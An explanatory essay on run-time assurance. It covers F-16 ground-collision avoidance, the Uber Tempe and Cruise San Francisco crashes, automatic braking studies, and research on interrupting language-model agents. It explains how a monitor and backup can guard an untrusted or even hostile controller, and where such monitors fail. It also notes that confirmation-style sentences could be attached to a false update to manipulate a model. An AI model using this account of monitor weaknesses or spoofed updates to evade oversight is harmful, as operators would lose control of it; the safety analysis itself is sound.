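The system also goes into standby when the landing gear is down. A landing aircraft is supposed to approach the ground, and Griffin and colleagues report that a study of automatic recovery during landing found a significant risk of false recoveries. They recommend automating more of the landing instead.

Older F-16s, including Taiwan's, have analogue flight controls that cannot run the Auto GCAS software, so engineers have had to develop a hybrid computer for them. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before radio calls from another pilot woke him. A month later, another Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea. It did not yet have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on its absence, because the system takes its data from the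 mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. The United States released new flight-control software for testing in July 2026, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### From pilots to untrusted software

In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the controller that may fail, and the automatic pull-up is the backup. Run-time assurance applies the same arrangement to software. An untrusted controller does the ordinary work, while a monitor checks each command and hands control to the backup if the command would lead to a state from which the backup could not recover. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this kind of design in 2001, reasoning that a complex controller can provide performance while a simple one that engineers understand provides safety.

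Bloomfield and Rushby note that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses the approach. They also warn that the monitor and backup add complexity and can introduce new failures, much as a faulty pull-up could.

The method is attractive mainly because it can support a proof of safety even if nobody understands the untrusted controller. Here, a state of the system is safe if no crash is occurring in it, and recoverable if the backup controller, taking over at that point, would keep the system safe from then on. The recoverable states are only some of the safe ones. For instance, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, one metre from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

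Before a command takes effect, the monitor calculates the state it would lead to. If that state is recoverable and the system would stay safe on the way there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup controls the next step.

Suppose the system is in a recoverable state, meaning that the backup could keep it safe forever from there. If the monitor allows the command, the next state is also recoverable, because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor blocks the command, the backup takes the next step. The next state is then recoverable too, because the backup can keep the system safe by continuing in the same way.

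A recoverable state therefore always leads to another recoverable state. Since every recoverable state is safe, a system that starts in one never crashes.

The proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands. The controller could be a neural network, a random number generator or a program written by an enemy, provided that it can't interfere with the monitor, the backup or the sensors. If the monitor treats some recoverable states as unrecoverable, it causes needless interrupts but no crashes. If it treats even one unrecoverable state as recoverable, the guarantee can fail.

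### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and there is a delay of 0.5 seconds between the interrupt and the start of braking. The distance needed to stop is

vτ + v²/2b = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres,

where v is the speed, τ the delay and b the braking power. The interrupt must come at least 35 metres before the obstacle.

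If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 37 metres, the monitor can let the car continue at the same speed, because 35 metres will remain at the next check. At 36 metres, it must interrupt, because only 34 metres would remain.

The guarantee assumes a correct model, adequate sensing, a bounded delay, a known hazard and a safe action that always exists. Here is what happens if the interrupt comes at 35 metres and one of the figures is wrong:

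| What is different | Distance needed | Car's speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 m | No impact |
| Wet road cuts braking to 6 m/s² | 43.3 m | 10 m/s |
| Delay is 1 second | 45 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Obstacle is 3 m closer than measured | 38 m | 6.9 m/s |
| Obstacle approaches at 2 m/s | 41 m | 8 m/s |

Designers can cover such errors by using the worst plausible figure for each quantity. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, a delay of 1 second, a measurement error of 3 metres and an obstacle approaching at 2 metres per second, the car would need about 65 metres to stop in time. It would then stop for many obstacles that it could have avoided later. The Air Force faced the same trade-off between misses and false alarms with its warnings.

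The assumption that the hazard is known is harder to cover with a margin. A monitor that compares a flight path with a map of the ground won't detect another aircraft. Air Combat Command describes a separate system for avoiding midair collisions, Auto ACAS, and an effort to combine it with Auto GCAS. Running both systems isn't enough, because each proof assumes that its own backup gets control. If a pull-up is the only way to miss a mountain but leads into the path of another aircraft, each monitor may classify the situation as recoverable even though no action avoids both collisions. A combined monitor has to check that a single action avoids both.

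There may also be no safe action. A fighter has enough thrust to climb away from most terrain, but a slower aircraft in a narrow canyon may not be able to climb over the walls. The FAA VAIL Project gives slower aircraft at least three escapes: straight up, climbing to the left and climbing to the right. The monitor can then wait until only one of them still clears the terrain. This allows later interrupts and makes more states recoverable, but the guarantee does not cover an aircraft that enters the canyon with no escape left.

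### Learned controllers in the air

In April 2024, DARPA, a US military research agency, announced that in September 2023 AI agents had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot. The agents had learned to fly partly through reinforcement learning. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

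These flights show that a learned controller can handle a real fighter at close quarters. They provide much less evidence about the backup, because it never had to take over. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a safety pilot very little time to react. The proof also doesn't apply to a human backup unless someone can guarantee what that person will do and how fast.

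Training a controller with an automatic backup can change what it learns. In 2022, Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents with run-time assurance active, and found that the agents sometimes came to depend on it. An agent that never experiences the consequences of heading for a wall has less reason to learn to turn away. While the backup works, a dependent agent is safe but may cause frequent interrupts. If the backup fails, as Auto GCAS did over South Korea, the agent may be more dangerous than one trained without a backup.

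The untrusted controller must therefore account for the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main software correctly judges a manoeuvre to be safe but has to choose a worse one, because the first would set off the emergency brakes. They also suggest changing the job so that a simple guard is enough. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track would not need AI to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles.

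### Harms that a monitor cannot recognise

The proof works for the F-16 because a collision with the ground is defined by the aircraft's position. A computer can describe the aircraft's state with a manageable set of numbers, determine which states are safe and predict which states will follow. Bloomfield and Rushby say that guarding an unreliable component depends on well-defined safety requirements, because otherwise nobody can tell when the system has gone wrong.

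An AI system that answers medical questions might tell someone that she can stop taking a drug. The answer could be harmless or fatal, depending on her illness, what her doctor has told her and whether she believes it. In principle, a description of the state could include all these facts, and harm could then be defined as a set of states. But nobody can measure such a state or reliably predict how each possible answer would change it, so a monitor cannot determine whether the next state is recoverable.

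It is also unclear what the backup should do. A car can usually brake, but a system that gives advice has no equivalent action that is always safe. Even saying nothing can be dangerous, because someone asking what to do about an overdose could die while waiting for an answer.

Designers can still get a guarantee by replacing the harm with something a program can measure. Suppose a system can make payments, and its designers worry that it will waste money. If the monitor keeps a running total and blocks any payment that would take it above £500, they can prove that the system never spends more than £500. However, the system could still send the whole £500 to a thief without violating the guarantee.

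A measurable definition of harm can also leave out some of the people at risk. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot Auto GCAS saved was making a strafing attack when the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive, a split second before it would have hit the ground. The software defined unsafe states as those in which the aircraft hit the ground, which excluded harm to the people he was shooting at.

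## Two self-driving car accidents, in Tempe and San Francisco

Auto GCAS can work from a map because mountains don't move. On a city street, the noticing process has to distinguish people from everything else and predict where they will go. In Tempe, Arizona, the software in an Uber test car took more than four seconds to predict a collision with a woman crossing the road, then delayed braking for one second when only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian, braked to a stop, and then drove on with her underneath.

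### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software was coming towards her at about 44 mph. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

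The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

The software then had to predict whether she would enter the car's path. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

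| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
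| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car was already slowing slightly during the last few seconds, but only because it had a right turn coming up.

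Discarding the earlier positions was a major cause of the failure. Suppose someone walks across a road at 1.4 metres per second and the software records her position every half second. Two records show that she has moved 0.7 metres towards the car's lane, so the software can predict when she will reach it. If a new classification deletes the first record, she appears stationary.

Even when the software kept the same classification long enough to predict the pedestrian's movement, its prediction was wrong because it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. It had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

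The sensors therefore detected the woman early enough, but the noticing process missed the threat. The software didn't have to identify her before braking, because a bicycle, a vehicle or an unknown object moving sideways into the car's lane would each have been a good reason to slow down.

### Why the software held back the brakes

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

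The worry was reasonable, because test cars did get hit from behind. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

A delay can filter out false alarms, since a mistaken detection may disappear in the next few readings. But Uber applied the delay only when gentle braking would not be enough, which is when there is the least time. The woman was about 22 metres away when suppression began, and a car at 43 mph covers about 19 metres in a second.

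The system also did not alert the operator when suppression began. It alerted her a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond. An alert at the start would have given her little more than a second, but there was less reason to delay the alert than the braking, because a false alert does less harm than a false emergency stop.

When the one second had passed, another rule kept the car from braking hard. The software applied the permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

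This rule treats a crash at 20 mph as no better than one at 40. In 2011, Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is about 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph and about 50% at 42 mph. Braking that fails to prevent a crash can therefore still save the pedestrian's life.

A rough calculation shows how much difference the rules made. Uber's software could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7, and it had only 1.2. If it had started braking at once within those limits, the car would have hit the woman at about 30 mph. If the braking could have built up four times as fast, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking that hard after a 0.2-second delay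 would have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph.

So removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. The limit on how fast the braking could increase also had to change, and an earlier prediction would have helped more than either change.

### The car's own braking system

The Volvo had come from the factory with an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and would brake if a collision was imminent and the driver hadn't responded. But the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, so it was off when the crash happened.

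Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Adding a backup controller to a car that already has one is a design problem in itself, as with the aircraft systems that might command conflicting escape maneuvers.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The company's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

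Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Both results suggest that Uber had switched off a system that would probably have prevented the woman's death.

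### The operator and the company

The Volvo system was off and Uber's own emergency braking was suppressed, so Uber relied on the operator as the backup. She was watching a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked only afterwards.

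The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and by doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

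Complacency is a serious problem for any design that uses a person as the backup. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make the person a less reliable backup. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times.

Uber had also removed some of the protection against complacency. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. The cars had cameras pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the about ten months before the crash, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, so Uber already had evidence that some operators weren't watching the road.

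Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking, it braked hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and the braking could build up four times as fast.
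- Volvo's braking system stayed on. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, and engineers set rules for which system had priority.
- Each car carried two people again, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The engineers had studied this crash closely by then, so we can't infer from this result how the software would handle a different unusual crossing.

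Uber also reported that removing suppression had not increased false emergency braking. This is evidence against the original reason for the delay, but only at speeds up to 25 mph. A slower car has more time to take another reading before it must brake hard, so the same software might produce more false alarms at 45 mph. In December 2020, Uber announced that it would sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

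### The accident in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the lane of an empty self-driving Cruise taxi that was pulling away from a traffic light, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

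Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published a redacted version of the firm's findings. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's scattered timings into a single sequence. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the taxi's software had predicted paths for both of them that were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for a possible collision, and the taxi maintained its speed even after the Nissan hit her.

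The software then lost track of the woman and classified her correctly only occasionally. She entered the taxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, and 0.78 seconds later it hit her at 18.6 mph. The software had sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before impact, after the taxi had covered more than 4 of those metres.

The software sent that command without identifying the obstacle as a person. It had detected something in the road immediately ahead, and Cruise had designed it to treat such an obstacle as a possible pedestrian. Uber's software had treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Cruise's rule was better, although in this case it took effect too late to prevent the impact.

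Cruise wrote that its taxi "unavoidably struck" the woman. Koopman disputes this, citing Exponent's finding that the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, even allowing for the brakes' response time. A human driver who first noticed her at that point would probably have hit her too. But a driver who had seen the Nissan hit someone in the next lane would have had almost three seconds' notice, and might already have been braking.

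### The wrong response after the stop

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. The interrupt would have partly worked if the taxi had stayed there, but a twentieth of a second later the taxi began to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph, and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her. She survived with serious injuries.

A separate part of the software chose what to do after a collision. According to a recall document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, this subsystem would either pull the taxi out of traffic or keep it where it was. It based this choice on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

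In this case, the taxi's own body had blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman just before the collision, and the software had not been tracking her properly. The software placed her at the side of the taxi instead of in front of it, according to Exponent's report, as quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian*. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and responded by pulling over. A map error contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

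Pulling over is often sensible, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had already come into conflict with the city over taxis that obstructed traffic and emergency crews. But a few minutes of obstruction does little harm compared with driving over someone. The software had just detected a collision with an obstacle that it treated as possibly a person, and it could no longer locate that person. Koopman argues that it should at least have waited for someone at Cruise's remote assistance centre to permit further movement. Staff there connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

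A second interrupt finally stopped the taxi. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement and made a front wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the taxi. The software then entered a restricted mode that gradually brought the taxi to a halt. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The interrupt protected her by accident, because the software was responding to an apparent fault in the taxi. It never classified her legs, although they were in the cameras' view throughout.

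Koopman adds that Exponent found no hardware that broke and no software that didn't do what its designers intended. Testing each component against its specification might therefore not have revealed the danger. The specification itself needed to cover a pedestrian trapped under the vehicle.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless vehicles. It told NHTSA that with the update, the taxi would have stayed still after this collision. The update changed how the cars respond after a collision, so it would not have prevented the first impact.

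Cruise's handling of the accident also delayed outside scrutiny. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met with officials on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but connection problems probably interfered in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. The report did not find that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the meetings.

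Cruise then paused all its driving operations and created the post of chief safety officer. Its chief executive resigned, nine other people left over the response to the accident, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

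### Automatic braking across millions of cars

Two accidents can show how an interrupt fails, but they are too few to measure how often interrupts succeed. The best evidence on success rates comes from ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, in which a human drives and the system brakes in an emergency.

The largest study is by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a project of carmakers and NHTSA that the research organisation MITRE runs. PARTS matched carmakers' vehicle equipment records to police crash reports. The data covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). WardsAuto reports that the crashes came from 16 states and that the analysis used about 2.1 million of them.

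Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle. The systems have improved, with the reduction rising from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for model years 2021–2023 (MITRE, 2025). According to MITRE, a later PARTS analysis of crashes that caused injuries found reductions of up to 60%. We would expect a larger effect on injuries if braking also makes some of the remaining crashes less severe, a benefit that Uber's software did not provide.

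The effect was much smaller for people outside vehicles. Cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people who were not in motor vehicles. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* explains that this group includes cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, so the figure isn't an estimate for pedestrians alone.

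A separate 2022 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at pedestrians alone and found that pedestrian braking reduced the risk of hitting them by about a quarter. She found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Pedestrians may therefore get little or no protection in those conditions, despite the average reduction.

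Both studies compare crashes among cars with and without the equipment, so they don't show what the system did in any particular crash. WardsAuto notes that the PARTS researchers hadn't yet determined whether the systems had activated. When an equipped car hit someone, the system might have missed the person, braked too late, or been switched off by the driver.

An interrupt can prevent many crashes without guaranteeing anyone's safety in a particular encounter. The PARTS figure implies that cars that would have had 100 rear-end crashes without automatic braking would have about 51 with it. Of 100 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles, about 91 would still happen. Regulators have good reason to want the systems in every car, even though pedestrians can't rely on them to stop a car in time.

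### False braking and the US rule

There is much less evidence about how often these systems brake unnecessarily. Police crash reports leave out needless stops unless they cause a crash, so PARTS could not have counted most of them. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of "phantom" braking in some models but gives no rate.

Complaints give a rough indication of how often false alarms happen. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with nothing in the way, or about one complaint for every 6,000 cars. The true number of false alarms could be far higher, because most drivers who experience one never report it. But some complaints may describe correct braking for a hazard the driver hadn't seen. Measuring the rate would require recordings from a representative sample of cars and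 someone to check whether each stop was necessary.

In April 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that requires automatic braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so these dates and speeds may have changed.

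The rule also limits false braking. The car must not brake hard in two tests, one where it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks and one where it passes between two parked cars. These tests cover two common sources of false alarms, but they don't measure how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary driving.

The pedestrian braking tests use adult and child dummies at set speeds on a clear track. They include no cyclists, so a car could pass them all without ever having stopped for someone with a bicycle.

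## Language-model agents interrupted during a task

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco kept taking sensor readings while their software drove, but a language-model agent may get no new information until it finishes what it is doing. Such an agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model writes some text, and the surrounding software carries out any tool call in it, such as a command to open a file. The software then adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again.

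Suppose a hospital uses an agent to shut down twelve old servers. While the agent is working, a nurse reports that server 7 runs the patient monitors on her ward. The agent's language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token from the text so far. The nurse's message can affect the next token only if the software running the agent has already inserted it into that text. Until then, the model will keep planning the shutdown, however urgent the message is, because it has no process of its own for detecting new messages.

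A message to an agent can wait for minutes if the software checks for messages only when the model has finished. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average to solve the programming problems in one test set. A message that arrived at a random moment in a six-minute run would wait three minutes on average and six at most.

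The software can also insert a message sooner. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a controller of about 200 lines of code that does this with an unmodified model. It closes the block of text in which the model reasons privately, adds the new information as an ordinary message, and lets the model continue with its earlier reasoning still in view. The controller was built for voice assistants, which people often talk over. In 20 live test conversations, it cut the average delay before the assistant's reply by 19%. The controller decides when to interrupt, since the model has no clock and no access to the microphone. To protect the nurse's patients, someone would also have to program the controller to recognise urgent messages.

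### What to cancel, keep and undo

The right response to an interrupt depends on whether it arrives before, during or after an action. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for coding agents that distinguishes four cases. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital.

| When the interrupt arrives | What Sema Code does | State of server 7 |
|---|---|---|
| After the model has written its plan, before any tool runs | Marks all the pending tool calls as cancelled | On |
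| Just before a particular tool call | Skips the call and records the cancellation | On, though other servers may be off |
| While a tool is running | Distinguishes a user's refusal, which it keeps in the history, from an ordinary stop signal | On, off or partway through shutting down |
| After the tools finish, before the model reasons again | Clears unfinished results and ends the loop | Off |

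Sema Code records cancelled calls because a call with no result would cause errors later. The record also helps the model distinguish servers it has shut down from those it only planned to shut down. The agent should keep work that the interrupt doesn't affect. If it has correctly shut down servers 1 to 6, for example, it has no reason to turn them back on.

The third case is the most awkward, because the agent may not know whether the action took effect. If it assumes the shutdown failed, it may leave the monitors off. If it was interrupted while making a payment and assumes the payment failed, it may pay twice. It therefore has to check the state of the world before doing anything else. Sema Code limits this uncertainty by running a batch of tool calls one at a time if any of them changes something, so at most one such call is left half-finished.

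In the fourth case, the agent has to undo something. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking a compensating action, if one exists, for every change already made outside the agent. Restarting server 7 would be such an action, but it couldn't undo the minutes when nobody was monitoring the nurse's patients.

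*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this process by logging tool calls and looking up a compensating action for each. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a web search but dangerous for a tool whose effects can't be reversed, or whose developer forgot to specify how to reverse them. Where people could get hurt, it would be safer to treat any tool without a compensating action as irreversible and ask for approval before using it.

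In Sema Code, the main agent can create sub-agents to do parts of a task. All of them share one stop signal, so a user can stop them together. The software can also move a slow command into the background so the conversation can continue. Background commands have their own termination signal, so a designer must make sure an emergency stop reaches them too.

Sema Code queues ordinary user messages that arrive while it is busy and delivers them once the current request is finished. This keeps messages from getting lost, but the nurse's warning would wait unless someone also pressed stop. Simon's objection to queues applies here, since the deadline may pass before the current task ends.

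*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar delay in a benchmark of 80,417 episodes for simulated robots. In each episode, a higher-priority instruction arrives during a series of navigation tasks. The robot must finish its current task, carry out the new instruction, and then resume the series from wherever it is. This delay is sensible for a request to tidy the cabinets, but it would be unsafe for a robot to finish its trip to the refrigerator before responding to a child in its path.

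### Stopping takes time too

The computers that run a model may keep working after the software sends a stop signal. In the NVIDIA paper *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent abandons one plan and starts another. Across 18 trials with widely used serving software, 170 tokens from abandoned plans still reached the recipient after the stop. In a test where the model was reading a long prompt, the new plan waited 3.2 seconds for the old work to reach a point where it could stop.

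The RETIRE system gives each plan a version number and checks it again just before delivering any output, so it never delivers text from an old version. It also keeps the results of reading any material that the old and new plans share. In the long-prompt test, RETIRE cut the wait from 3.2 seconds to 0.13, but the total time from the interruption until the new run finished fell only from 14.6 seconds to 9.9.

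In the earlier example of Simon's theory, the system had 5 seconds to act on a threat, and the response took 2 seconds. A 3.2-second wait would make that response too late, even if the system noticed and classified the threat instantly. RETIRE would remove most of the wait, but a response that required another 10 seconds of model output would still come too late. An agent that faces such deadlines needs a simple emergency response that its software can start without calling the model.

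Frequent interruptions make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions of coding agents, taken from the busiest two minutes in a month of records. With ordinary stop signals, up to 22 abandoned runs were using the computers at once, and only three of the nine final requests produced any output, compared with all nine under RETIRE. This resembles Simon's case of a stimulus that keeps interrupting the response to it, except that here the abandoned runs cause the delay.

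RETIRE can withhold text, but it can't take back a command the agent has already sent to server 7. Zhang and colleagues leave the handling of such actions to the agent's own software.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

A model that receives a message in the middle of its reasoning still has to use it correctly. In a study first released in October 2025, Wu and colleagues tested this on school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming problems. Their main results cover the models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. They first let each model solve a problem without interruption and measured the length of its reasoning. They then interrupted it at points between 10% and 90% of that length.

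In one condition, Wu and colleagues ended the model's reasoning and made it answer. The model usually did better the later they stopped it, which is useful because an early answer may be better than none. But on the harder problems, a model stopped early often kept reasoning inside its answer, a behavior they call reasoning leakage. The answer could be up to ten times as long as usual, so a user who needed it at once would still have to wait. In programming tasks, some of the extra reasoning appeared as comments in the code.

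In another condition, Wu and colleagues asked the model to hurry but let it continue reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. They call this panic, which they define as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space for text. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Training or prompting a model to reason briefly may not help. When they asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning short throughout, panic occurred in 13.1% of cases on one set of hard problems, compared with 3.8% normally.

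In the third condition, which is closest to the nurse's message, Wu and colleagues changed a fact in each problem and then sent a correction while the model was working. In one programming problem, for example, judges could award scores from 0 upwards until the correction raised the minimum to 1. The model's instructions had told it to expect updates, but it often went back and forth between the two versions or continued with the old one. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops when the correction came late. They attribute about 80% of the errors after corrections to this pattern, which they call self-doubt.

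Adding a few sentences after the correction can reduce the model's doubt about it. These sentences are written as if the model itself had confirmed that the update came from the user. They solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions, but not on the hardest mathematics or on programming. They also create a security risk, because someone could attach them to a false update. A model has to accept genuine corrections without obeying everyone who can get a message into its input.

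When models did use the correction, they rarely had to start again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the correction came late. Starting over after 90% of a run would have taken 190%.

These were single interruptions in problems that involved no tools, so a wrong answer had no effect outside the test. The researchers could not run the full test on commercial models, because the companies' interfaces do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. An agent built on such a model can receive the nurse's warning midway through its reasoning only if the company provides a way to insert it.

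### Changing the request during a web task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents that were acting on websites, where an earlier click can affect what happens later. They took 165 tasks involving shopping, maps, a forum, a code repository and a shop's management system, and rewrote each request so that it was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. They then sent the agent a message that added the missing detail, corrected the error or withdrew the extra condition. They normally sent it once the agent had taken 60% as many actions as in an earlier run without the message.

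The results for added details were as follows:

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Completed with it | Completed without it but failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

The agents clearly used the messages, and an interruption rarely spoiled a task that would otherwise have succeeded. But even the best agent failed 74 of the 165 tasks after receiving the missing detail. The interruptions may not have caused all of these failures, because the agent might have failed some of the tasks even with complete instructions from the start. The comparison runs don't show how many failures the interruptions caused, because the agents in those runs never received the missing detail.

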